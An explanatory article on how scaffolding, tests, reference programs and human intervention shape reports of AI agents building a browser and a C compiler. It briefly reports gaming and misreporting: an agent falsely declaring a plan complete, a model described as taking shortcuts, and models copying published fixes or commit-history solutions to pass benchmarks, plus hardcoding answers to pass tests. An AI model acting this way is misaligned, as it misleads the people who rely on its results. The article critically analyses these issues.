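# How Scaffolding, Test Suites and Reference Programs Affect Reports of AI Agents Building Large Software

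## What a report that AI built a program leaves open

A coding agent combines a large language model with ordinary software that lets the model read and change files and run commands. Programmers first gave these agents small jobs, such as fixing one reported bug. In 2026 companies began to report that agents had done much larger jobs with little human help. According to these reports, agents had built a web browser, an operating system and a C compiler (a program that turns C source code into processor instructions), and had translated a large JavaScript runtime into another programming language.

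These reports describe what a model, meaning the trained AI system itself, produced with the help of a setup that people built around it, though readers tend to take them as news about the model alone. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback around the model. Had he put in less, the same model would presumably have produced a worse compiler, and readers would have thought less of the AI.

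### One turn of a coding agent

A model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program by itself. Engineers call the software that does this for it a scaffold or, just as often, a harness. They use the terms loosely, and Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to clarify them. An agent is a model running inside a scaffold.

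*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a closing message or a tool request, such as a command to run. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to the closing message as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls.

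Suppose a user wants a calculator that evaluates typed expressions. The model outputs a request to read the existing file, and the scaffold pastes the file's contents into the prompt. The model then outputs an edit that adds addition and multiplication, followed by a request to run the tests. One test fails because the program printed 20 for the input 2+3*4 instead of 14. The scaffold adds this error message to the prompt, and the model's next edit makes the program multiply before it adds. The tests then pass. The same model wrote both versions, but its prompt included the error message when it wrote the second.

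The prompt grows with every step, and each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. Scaffolds handle this limit very differently. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran models in three scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool, and an attempt ends when the history outgrows the window. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. A scaffold for a very large project may also restart the model whenever it stops, or run many copies of it on separate parts of the code.

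The error in the calculator example came from a test suite, a collection of automatic checks that each run a program on some input and compare the result with the expected one. The model learned from the failed check both that something was wrong and what the right answer was. Visible tests are those the agent can read or run while it works, and held-out tests are used only for scoring and never shown to the agent.

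There is often also a reference implementation, an existing program, usually written by people, that does what the agent has to build. An agent that can read its source code can follow its design piece by piece. A port, the translation of an existing program into another programming language, has a reference implementation by definition. If the agent can run the old program on any input it chooses, the program serves as an oracle. An oracle shows the expected output even for inputs that nobody thought to include in a test suite. For example, existing calculators differ on whether -2^2 is 4 or -4, and the agent can't work out by reasoning which behaviour the user wants copied, but it can find out by running the user's old calculator.

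### The inputs behind "AI built X"

At least eight things affect such a result: the model, the scaffold, the tests, any reference implementation, the prompt and specification, the budget and number of attempts, human intervention during the run, and any code the model remembers from training. Any of them can make the claim seem more impressive than it is.

A report may name only one model when the agent passed part of the work to a second. The scaffold can also contain human knowledge of the task. If an engineer has already split a browser into a dozen parts and written instructions for each, the agent didn't have to work out that split. Similarly, a mature public test suite for a programming language records odd cases that other people discovered over many years, and an agent that can run the suite doesn't have to discover them itself. An agent that can see the tests can also pass them without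 building a working program. For example, a calculator with the answer 14 typed in for the input 2+3*4 passes that test without doing any arithmetic.

A report that mentions only the finished program leaves out whether the agent worked from a reference implementation or a precise specification. A reference implementation settles most design questions, so the job may be closer to translation than invention. A precise specification settles what to build, which is a large part of the work on many real projects. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at the research institute Epoch AI, said in a podcast that on very precisely specified tasks agents can keep working for many times the length of their context window, because they can track their progress.

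"Little human help" can mean that nobody typed any code. A person may still have noticed that the agent had stalled, rewritten its instructions, added a test for a bug it kept introducing, and chosen which version to keep. Few people would call a junior engineer's program unaided if a senior engineer had done these things.

Budget matters because money buys both longer runs and more of them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, but only a one in ten billion chance of succeeding in all ten. A company that reports its single success without the number of attempts has reported pass@k without giving k.

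Remembered code is the hardest of these inputs to check. A model may reproduce code it saw in training instead of working it out, which is called memorisation, or contamination when it distorts a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason for abandoning a popular set of real bug-fixing tasks. The same concern applies to compilers, browsers and operating systems, because there is plenty of public code for all three.

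Looking up the answer during the run is a separate problem and easier to fix. In early runs where the agents had web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off web access. The answer can also be on the agent's own disk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped another test, SWE-Bench Pro, after it found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Cutting network access doesn't remove what a model has memorised, so evaluators also need tasks the model cannot have seen. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, used private company code and contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs, but claimed only that no documented route for contamination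 remained. Nobody can do the same for a C compiler, because the language is decades old.

### How a model can look worse than it is

The same inputs can also lower a result. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the work they put into prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation produces low scores that are poor evidence of what the model can do.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports results on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of published scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own scaffold, and 78% in Claude Code. The team then checked the failures by hand. They found that the automatic grader had rejected acceptable answers on eight tasks and that a dead download link had made another task impossible. Accounting for these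 problems raised the Claude Code score to 95%. The grading errors had gone unnoticed when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them.

A poor scaffold can do this kind of damage through mundane details. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a very small context window and changed only how the scaffold shortened old tool output and reacted to stalled work. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks. Time limits can do the same kind of damage. Arjmandi stopped every run after twenty minutes and graded whatever code existed. Of the 81 runs that hit the limit, 22 had already produced a passing solution, and a rule that failed every unfinished run would have counted all 22 as failures.

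Tests can also be faulty. OpenAI audited tasks from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

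More effort would sometimes have improved a disappointing result, but someone has to rerun the experiment to find out, as Carlini did when he ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

### Why the model has no single share of a gain

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one under study, so that people mistake its effect for that of the factor they are studying. Companies usually improve their scaffolds between one model and the next, so the scaffold is a confound in almost any comparison of an old result with a new one. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes such a comparison as one between "two systems, not two models".

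The following numbers are invented. Each is a score out of 100 on the same set of tasks.

| | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 30 |
| New model | 25 | 70 |

A company that ran the old model in a minimal scaffold last year and runs the new model in a full one today will report a rise from 10 to 70. Changing only the model would have added 15 of those 60 points (10 to 25), and changing only the scaffold would have added 20 (10 to 30). The other 25 points appear only when both change. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. In this example, the new model makes good use of tools that the old one mostly wasted.

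The 25 points come from neither the model nor the scaffold alone. If the company had swapped the model first and the scaffold second, the model would seem to have added 15 points and the scaffold 45. If it had swapped the scaffold first, the scaffold would seem to have added 20 points and the model 40. The model's share of the gain is therefore a quarter or two thirds, depending on the order of the swaps, which has nothing to do with how good the model is. Averaging the two orders gives the model 27.5 points, but that is an accounting rule, and no experiment would produce that number.

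The size of the interaction also depends on whether gains are measured in points or as multiples. In the minimal scaffold, the new model scores 2.5 times as high as the old one, and the full scaffold triples the old model's score. Multiplying the original score of 10 by both factors predicts 75 for the combination, slightly more than the actual 70, so the large bonus in points becomes a slight shortfall. The four scores in the table are the same either way, and a reader who has all of them, rather than only the 10 and the 70, can answer any definite question, such as how much the new model adds for someone who already has the full scaffold (40 points).

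Real results can be stranger than those in the invented table. On the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 42% in Claude Code, while Opus 4.5 scored 42% and 78%. The newer model was therefore 9 points worse in CORE-Agent but 36 points better in Claude Code. These scores come from single runs with the faulty grading still in place, so the exact differences are unreliable. Large interactions are also not the rule. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, Liu and Han found that switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same scaffold a second time.

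Those tables vary two inputs. A table that varied eight, each either present or absent, would have 256 cells, and the announcement of a finished program gives the result for one of them.

### With every aid, or with none

Reports of finished programs tend not to separate what a model can do with every aid people can give it from what it would do on a project that has none. Unaided capability here means what a model achieves with a minimal scaffold and without being given tests or a reference implementation.

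A success with these aids is still legitimate, and it is useful to a firm that wants to move an old program into a new language. The firm has the old program, and probably its tests, so a success under the same conditions is close to the forecast it needs. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues that if agents succeed where the tests or the specification are precise, we should expect them to build other software of that nature, up to some level of complexity. His colleague Adamczewski agrees but points out that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar, and that people generalise further anyway. A web browser is similar in size to other large software, but people had written down more about its correct behaviour before the agent began than they have for most large programs.

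A new product may have no test suite to run and no reference program to compare against, and its makers may not know what the right output is until customers complain. An agent can still get some feedback by writing its own tests, as good agents do, but those tests depend on the model's interpretation of the task. If the model thinks -2^2 equals 4, it will write a calculator that returns 4 and a test that expects 4, and the test will pass even though the user wanted -4.

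## Cursor's web browser and what "from scratch" covered

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, announced that its agents had built a web browser called FastRender. Chief executive Michael Truell wrote on X that it "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without a break or human intervention. Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post had over 6 million views and that the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Truell also claimed that the browser had more than 3 million lines of code, a from-scratch rendering engine (the part that turns a page's code into a picture) and "a custom JS VM", meaning its own software for running the JavaScript programs in web pages.

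Wilson Lin, the engineer who started the project, made smaller claims. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. He too described the task as building a browser from scratch, but never wrote that the result worked. He wanted to find out whether a scaffold could keep that many agents busy on one project, and used the browser as a large task to test this.

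### Between one and three million lines

Several other line counts have been reported. Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, whom Buntz (2026) quoted in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, gave one. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who tried the browser himself, gave another.

| Lines of code | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million, in 1,000 files | Lin, January | What the agents wrote in close to a week |
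| About 1.3 million | Topoleski, April | What the agents wrote in six days |
| About 1.6 million | Willison, January | Lines of Rust, the project's programming language, with no further basis |
| Over 3 million | Truell, January | "Thousands of files", with no further basis |
| 3.16 million | Buntz, April | All Rust source files in the repository |

Only Buntz explains his total, which includes third-party libraries copied into the project, test data, the agents' working notes and generated documentation. Truell's figure probably includes the same kinds of material, and the lower figures probably exclude most of it. Some of the gap may also come from the dates of the counts, because the repository kept changing.

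Even an agreed line count would be poor evidence of what the browser can do. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted by Red Hot Cyber, objected that Ladybird and Servo, two independent browser engines, do much more in about a million lines each. Software Improvement Group, a consultancy that sells code-analysis tools, estimated in *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) that FastRender represented 110 person-years of work. It calculated this by applying average programmer productivity to the amount of code, so the estimate adds no evidence beyond the line count. The extra lines also have to be maintained, and the same analysis scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system.

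### How the scaffold divided the work

Lin described several failed versions of the scaffold in *Towards self-driving codebases*. He first asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and then kept telling it to continue. It lost track of the plan and declared success long before it was done. Later he gave a group of agents with equal roles a shared file in which each noted what it was working on. Agents had to lock the file before changing it and often forgot to unlock it, so twenty of them did about as much work as one to three. They also stuck to small, safe changes, because none was responsible for the hard parts.

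In the design Lin's January account describes, agents have different roles. A planner reads the existing code and writes tasks. If an area of the browser is too big for it, the planner starts a sub-planner for that area, which can start its own sub-planners. A worker takes one task, works only on that task until it is done, and adds the result to the shared code. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether the work should continue. If it should, the next cycle starts fresh, which keeps agents from drifting off course as their histories grow.

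Lin's team later removed the judge because by then the agents were reasonably good at finishing their assigned tasks. In the final design, each worker sends its planner a note on what it did and any concerns, and the planner uses these notes to write further tasks. In his first account, Lin describes the judge and sub-planners working together, but in his second, the judge is removed before the sub-planners are added, so it is unclear which version ran for the week.

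At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, roughly 300 to a machine, Lin told Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. To reach that number, Cursor's staff split the browser into separate work streams, such as styling, and gave each its own machine and instructions, so people did some of the top-level planning.

Lin also told Willison that nobody can steer a run once it has started, only stop it, so Truell's "without human intervention" looks fair for the week itself. But the research project lasted about three weeks, on top of Lin's earlier experiments, and people rewrote the instructions between runs. An early instruction to implement the web's specifications led agents deep into features that hardly any page uses. The agents neglected speed until the instructions required it and the scaffold enforced time limits. The architecture of an early version could not grow into a full browser,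 which Lin blamed on his own specification. He also found that asking for "20-100 tasks" produced much more ambitious plans than asking for "many tasks".

People made these corrections after watching earlier runs go wrong, and a reader who hears only about the final week would credit the model with them. Lin thought that "the harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more". He published no measurements to support this, or to support his view that GPT-5.2 keeps working longer than Opus 4.5, which he said tends to stop early and take shortcuts. He was rebuilding the scaffold in the same months as he changed models, so his experience can't separate the effects of the two very well.

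### A hundred broken commits

Two days after Lin's post, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile FastRender. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported 34 errors and said that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. The project's automatic checks were failing, but changes had gone in anyway. Cursor had published no instructions for running the browser and had not pointed to any version known to work. The programmer concluded that the browser had seemingly never been able to build.

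Lin says the errors were a deliberate tradeoff. When his team required every commit to be fully correct, one typo could stop the whole system, as many agents tried to fix the same mistake and got in each other's way. So the team let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. According to Lin, the error rate stayed low and steady.

This makes the 100 broken commits weaker evidence than they seem. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, so 100 commits could cover just six minutes. The browser could easily have compiled an hour earlier, and Cursor did have video of it displaying pages. The commit rate doesn't excuse the first public version, which did not compile. Lin himself wrote that a system like this needs a separate clean copy, which an agent repairs before each release.

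In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that a few days later he followed newly added build instructions and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. His own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark that should have appeared once was repeated.

Who repaired the code is less certain. The same critic, writing on Hacker News as embedding-shape, confirmed that the newer version passed the compiler's check but saw signs in the commit history that the agents hadn't managed this on their own. Lin wrote that the system had made "the vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made a few. Even a few could matter, since a handful of small fixes can be enough to get a broken program running.

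### Which parts came from elsewhere

To show a page, a browser reads its HTML (the content) and CSS (the styling), works out which styles apply to each element, calculates where each element goes, and draws the result. It also runs any JavaScript on the page. Programmers rarely write the code for all these steps themselves, because free libraries exist for most of them.

A commenter called nindalf found html5ever, cssparser and rquickjs in FastRender's list of libraries and dismissed the project as "just servo" with extra steps. Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started, is the source of html5ever and cssparser, which read HTML and CSS. The third library, rquickjs, connects Rust programs to QuickJS, a separate JavaScript engine. FastRender also used Taffy, which is not part of Servo, to calculate positions in flexbox and grid, two common CSS systems for arranging boxes. The agents had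 copied Taffy's code into the project and kept modifying it. They used Skia to draw graphics and HarfBuzz to shape text, as Chrome does.

Much of the browser did not come from Servo. Lin distinguished the flexbox and grid code from the project's other layout methods, for ordinary text, blocks and tables. Willison thought the obvious display glitches showed that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. Buntz quotes Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, as calling FastRender "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine, which he is unlikely to have said about a copy of his own project.

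The browser still wasn't built "from scratch" in any ordinary sense, and Lin largely conceded this. He told Willison that he had instructed the agents to build from scratch but never specified which components they had to write themselves. Taffy was left over from the project's early days. One agent added QuickJS so it could continue its own task, knowing that others were still writing the JavaScript engine, and planned to remove the library later. JavaScript was switched off when Lin demonstrated the browser about a week after the announcement, so Truell's "custom JS VM" existed only as unfinished code. Lin called the use of libraries an oversight in the instructions and wrote that a later run corrected it with a list of forbidden libraries.

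A ban on libraries doesn't stop agents from borrowing designs. Software Improvement Group quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who read the planning documents the agents wrote for themselves and found that the agents had used Servo and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, as guides. The model had very probably also seen the code of both in training. A list of libraries won't show whether an agent followed a structure that human engineers worked out, even if it wrote every line of a component itself.

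### Did the agents have browser tests?

Earlier that January, Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI. He explained that "the cheat code is the conformance suites", meaning public collections of tests that check whether a program follows a standard. Browser makers share a very large one, the Web Platform Tests. Without such tests, somebody has to notice errors such as a misplaced table column on a real page and trace them back to the code.

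Willison recalled this argument when FastRender appeared and thought he might have been off by three years. But Lin's two accounts and his answers to Willison don't show that the agents ran the Web Platform Tests. Neither account gives a score on them, and Software Improvement Group analysed only the structure of the code. FastRender therefore provides no evidence about how much a conformance suite helps.

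The agents did have other help. The project included the official specifications for HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and comments in the code refer to them, so the agents evidently read at least some of them. They also had the Rust compiler, which rejects many kinds of mistake before a program runs. Lin told Willison that, at least in the earlier stages, the scaffold gave the model screenshots of its pages, with instructions to compare them with a "golden sample", a picture of the correct result.

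The screenshots probably mattered most. A specification describes what to build but doesn't show whether the agent has succeeded, and a browser that puts every paragraph in the wrong place can still compile. Lin had chosen a browser partly because anyone can see how well the work is going, and the screenshots let the model see this too. If the golden samples were pictures from an existing browser, which is the obvious way to get them, that browser was a reference implementation for those pages.

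### Twenty thousand lines in three days

embedding-shapes did not stop at criticism. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reported on the result, a browser called one-agent-one-browser. Over three days embedding-shapes had directed a single agent, OpenAI's Codex, to write 20,000 lines of Rust that display HTML and CSS. The project used no Rust libraries at all, though it left drawing text and images to the operating system. Willison opened his blog in it and found everything in the right place apart from one missing image. He also found the code quite readable.

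Willison had believed that building a browser would take an elaborate multi-agent scaffold and millions of lines of code. He now wrote that one agent "driven by a talented engineer" was enough for a solid basic version. In a reply to the commenter Imustaskforhelp, he added that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms of agents are worthwhile. FastRender had seemed to him the first real example of something only a swarm could do.

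The smaller browser is fair evidence against the claim that FastRender needed a swarm to achieve its visible results. By Willison's count, FastRender had 80 times as much code, yet the two browsers rendered his blog about equally well. Cursor's evidence for the swarm consists largely of commits per hour, tokens and lines of code, which all measure how much the agents produced.

But it has serious problems as a comparison of one agent with many. The person driving the single agent could correct a bad decision immediately, whereas Lin's agents ran for days with nobody able to redirect them. Before starting, embedding-shapes had also studied FastRender's failures, and banned outside libraries from the beginning. FastRender's agents had a broader goal, too. They were working on a JavaScript engine and much else that doesn't show up in a picture of a blog, and some of that code might have been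 useful later. So the smaller browser may owe its quality to the single agent, the human, the narrower goal or the clearer rules. A proper test would give one agent and a swarm the same model, instructions and token budget, keep people out of both runs, and score the two browsers on pages not used to develop either one.

### A browser checked against Chromium

Later in 2026 the programmer Senko Rašić tried something in between. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes SWB, which Claude models have been writing for him since early October. He tells the agent which websites should work, for example that he wants to read the BBC and post on Hacker News, and leaves every technical decision to it. If it asks him a technical question, he tells it to do whatever it recommends. He doesn't read Rust and has never looked at the code.

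Rašić's ground rules deal with much of what people had objected to in FastRender. The agent may use general libraries, such as image decoders, but must write anything specific to browsers itself. It may not copy code from existing browsers or use a finished engine, and it must record every source it consults. It may, however, run Chromium as an oracle. To find out how a feature should behave, the agent writes a small test page, opens it in Chromium and makes SWB behave the same way. Rašić ignores the Web Platform Tests, but an agent using this method can produce its own tests as it goes, and it has written about 500,000 lines of them, compared with 400,000 lines for the browser.

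After seven weeks, Rašić was using SWB for everyday reading. It has its own JavaScript engine, though it still struggles with complicated web applications. On the BBC's page, all 2,745 elements were within 2 pixels of their positions in Chromium. Cursor published nothing nearly as precise about FastRender, but the BBC's page was one the agent had been told to get right, and it could check its work against Chromium. Results on pages that weren't targets would be more informative, but the only evidence there is Rašić's remark that he opens random links in SWB.

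Rašić also tried parallel work in the first days, when Claude used many sub-agents at once, but they edited the same files and then spent their time resolving the conflicts. He told Claude to build one feature at a time, a human decision that he says rescued the project, and it has gone smoothly since. Lin had similar trouble before he introduced planners, so Rašić's experience is evidence against running many agents without a good way of dividing the work, and weaker evidence against Cursor's final design.

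The work used spare capacity on a $100-a-month subscription, and Rašić estimates that it would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at normal prices. For FastRender, Software Improvement Group cites an unattributed estimate of several million dollars. Better models may explain some of the difference, since SWB's main one, Claude Opus 5.5, came out eight months after FastRender. Rašić's agent also had Chromium to consult, a short list of target sites and seven weeks to work through them one feature at a time. Nobody has tested GPT-5.2 under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the newer model.

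## Anthropic's C compiler, its test suites and its use of GCC

On February 5, 2026, a few weeks after Cursor's announcement, Anthropic published Carlini's account of a C compiler that Claude agents had written. The agents had large test suites, and Carlini described most of the other help he gave them. Cursor's agents may not have used a conformance suite, though Willison had called such suites the cheat code for building a browser.

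Carlini ran 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel for two weeks, without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, they took in 2 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and put out 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust that depends only on the language's standard library. The agents put out roughly 1,400 tokens per finished line. A line of code takes perhaps a dozen, so nearly all the output must have been commands, notes, reasoning, tests and code that the agents later replaced.

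According to Carlini, the compiler, usually called CCC for "Claude's C Compiler", can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles several large programs, including the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, the free compiler that people normally use to build Linux.

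Carlini also lists CCC's limitations. Strictly speaking, a compiler only translates C into assembly language. An assembler then turns this into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. The agents had only begun on an assembler and a linker, and both were buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. An x86 computer also starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. CCC's output for this code was over 60 kilobytes, so the build uses GCC for this part. CCC also fails to compile some projects, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking existing features.

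### An endless loop and a folder of locks

Claude Code eventually stops and waits for human input, so Carlini put it in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session began in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and the agent had no memory of earlier sessions. In the prompt, Carlini told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect.

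Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed READMEs and progress notes. Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers and a book on the C standard, read these READMEs for Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). They average 560 lines, and he suspected that they were edited versions of human-written prompts. Carlini's account suggests instead that the agents wrote them. Carlini says he specified some of the design, such as the kind of intermediate form the compiler should use between C and assembly, but gave no detail on how to build it. Anthropic hadn't released the prompts when Jones wrote, so he couldn't check.

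An agent claims a task by writing a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control system Git forces the second to pick another. No planner assigns the work, and most agents take the next obvious problem.

Lin also tried locks at Cursor, and his agents often forgot to release them. Carlini's locks may have worked better because a forgotten lock blocks only one task, whereas Lin's agents all had to lock the same file. The test suites also gave Carlini's agents hundreds of separate problems to choose from. Or Opus 4.6 may be better at following such rules.

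Carlini gave a few agents permanent jobs. One merged duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the efficiency of the compiled code. Others criticised the design and maintained the documentation. He assigned an agent to duplicate code because he knew that models often rewrite functions that already exist, so this part of the scaffold relied on an engineer's experience of how AI-written projects go wrong.

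### Tests built around the agents' mistakes

Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment. He argues that the checks have to be nearly perfect because the agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts that build open-source programs and check the results, and watched the agents work so that he could design new tests for the mistakes he saw. Near the end, the agents began to break existing features whenever they added new ones. Carlini then added continuous integration, which tests every change automatically, and stricter rules to keep out changes that broke working code.

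He also made the tests print only a few lines and save the rest in a log file, because thousands of lines of output would fill an agent's context window. Errors in the log have the word ERROR and the reason on the same line, so that a text search finds both. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and will spend hours running tests if nothing stops it, so a fast mode runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stays the same between runs, so a new failure means that the code has got worse. Different agents get different samples, so together they cover much more of the suite.

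Jones used a rough calculation to show how much a project of this size depends on testing. CCC has 351 source files. If a model gets each file right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 351 are right is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. If the compiler is instead split into 32 parts of 11 files each, and each part can be tested separately, a part comes out right about 31% of the time, and 13 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct version. (Jones's post has 3.1%, but his 13 attempts only fit 31%.) Tests are needed to identify which version to keep. The real numbers would be different, because agents repair files instead of rewriting them and tests miss some errors.

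Carlini describes agent teams as working "without active human intervention". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes an X user who objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and working around problems that had stopped the agents. Carlini's account supports the objection, because he watched the agents and changed their environment while they wrote the compiler. The $20,000 doesn't include his time, and he doesn't say how many hours he spent.

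### GCC as an oracle for the Linux kernel

While many tests in the suite were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on compiling a different small open-source program. Compiling the Linux kernel couldn't be divided this way. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made little more progress than one would have.

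Carlini solved this with GCC. A kernel build compiles thousands of C files separately and links them at the end, so it can use different compilers for different files. He wrote a script that compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, CCC had compiled its share correctly. If it didn't, the agent could switch some of CCC's files to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down where the problem was.

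As an invented example, suppose the kernel has 2,800 files and CCC miscompiles 20 of them. A build that uses CCC for everything always fails. If the script instead gives CCC a random 5% of the files, each bad file has a 95% chance of going to GCC. The build succeeds if all 20 go to GCC, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%. The other 64% of builds fail, and more than half of those contain exactly one bad file. In those builds, the bad file is one of about 140 that CCC compiled, and an agent can find it in at most eight more builds by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

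Random samples also lead the agents to different bugs. If two agents' builds both fail, the chance that they share any bad file is only about 12%. If CCC got 1% of the files instead of 5%, 82% of builds would succeed and reveal no bug. If it got 20%, nearly every build would fail, with an average of four bad files to isolate.

The method can easily miss failures that involve two files. Carlini encountered pairs that worked when CCC compiled either file alone but failed when it compiled both, and a particular pair lands in the same 5% sample only about once in 400 builds. To find these pairs, he used delta debugging, which systematically shrinks a failing set of files until only those needed for the failure remain.

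The agents used GCC as an oracle to find which files CCC had miscompiled, but they still had to work out why and fix the compiler. Finding the right file among thousands is a large part of debugging a kernel, though, and Carlini devised the method after the agents got stuck. Without GCC, a single agent might have got through the kernel slowly, since no other agent would have overwritten its fixes, or it might have failed to locate the bugs at all. Carlini reports no run without GCC, so it is unclear which would have happened.

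### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Carlini has used the compiler project as a benchmark across the Claude 4 series. He writes that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. If nothing but the model changed, Opus 4.6 is a big improvement over Opus 4.5.

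He doesn't say that the rest stayed the same, and some details suggest it didn't. He calls agent teams a new approach and the scaffold a "very early research prototype". He wrote tests in response to mistakes he saw, added continuous integration late in the project, and started using GCC only when the agents reached the kernel. If he did all this during the Opus 4.6 run, as seems likely, Opus 4.5 worked without these aids. He doesn't give the number of agents or the budget for the earlier runs either.

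However, the GCC script helped only with the kernel, and Opus 4.5 had already failed on other large programs, so the lack of the script doesn't explain that failure. Opus 4.5 evidently had test suites too, since it passed them. The difference between the models may therefore explain some of the improvement, but the build scripts, continuous integration, extra agents and a larger budget could each have helped with large programs as well.

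Running Opus 4.5 several times with the final tests, scaffold, oracle and budget would settle much of this. The comparison would slightly favour Opus 4.6 if Carlini designed the tests around Opus 4.6's mistakes. Later models are harder to compare because CCC's code has been public since February 2026 and their training data may include it.

### Lattner's review and the question of prior art

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a framework used by many modern compilers, and started its C compiler, Clang. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) examines CCC's code and its history. The first major commit laid out the basic architecture, and the design closely follows LLVM's, down to names such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg. He calls CCC a "competent textbook implementation", the kind a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He was impressed that the agents kept so many connected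 parts consistent, but he found nothing new in the design.

Lattner thinks Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Several critics quoted by InfoQ agree, and count this against the result. One stressed that the agents had trained on the code they were asked to reproduce. Lattner finds this criticism "ridiculous", because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

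His reply works against the charge of cheating, but it is less useful for judging what else the model could build. If CCC is largely a translation from memory, its success is good evidence about other programs with famous public equivalents, but weaker evidence about the rest. Lattner accepts something close to this when he writes that implementing known abstractions differs from inventing new ones.

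It is hard to establish how much the model remembered. Jones searched for some of CCC's comments and found no matches. This makes wholesale copying less likely, but a translation into Rust could easily have new comments. Lattner mentions that others found standard headers and utility code that strongly resemble existing versions. Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the new program's writers have never seen the old one's code, and a model trained on GCC can't meet that condition.

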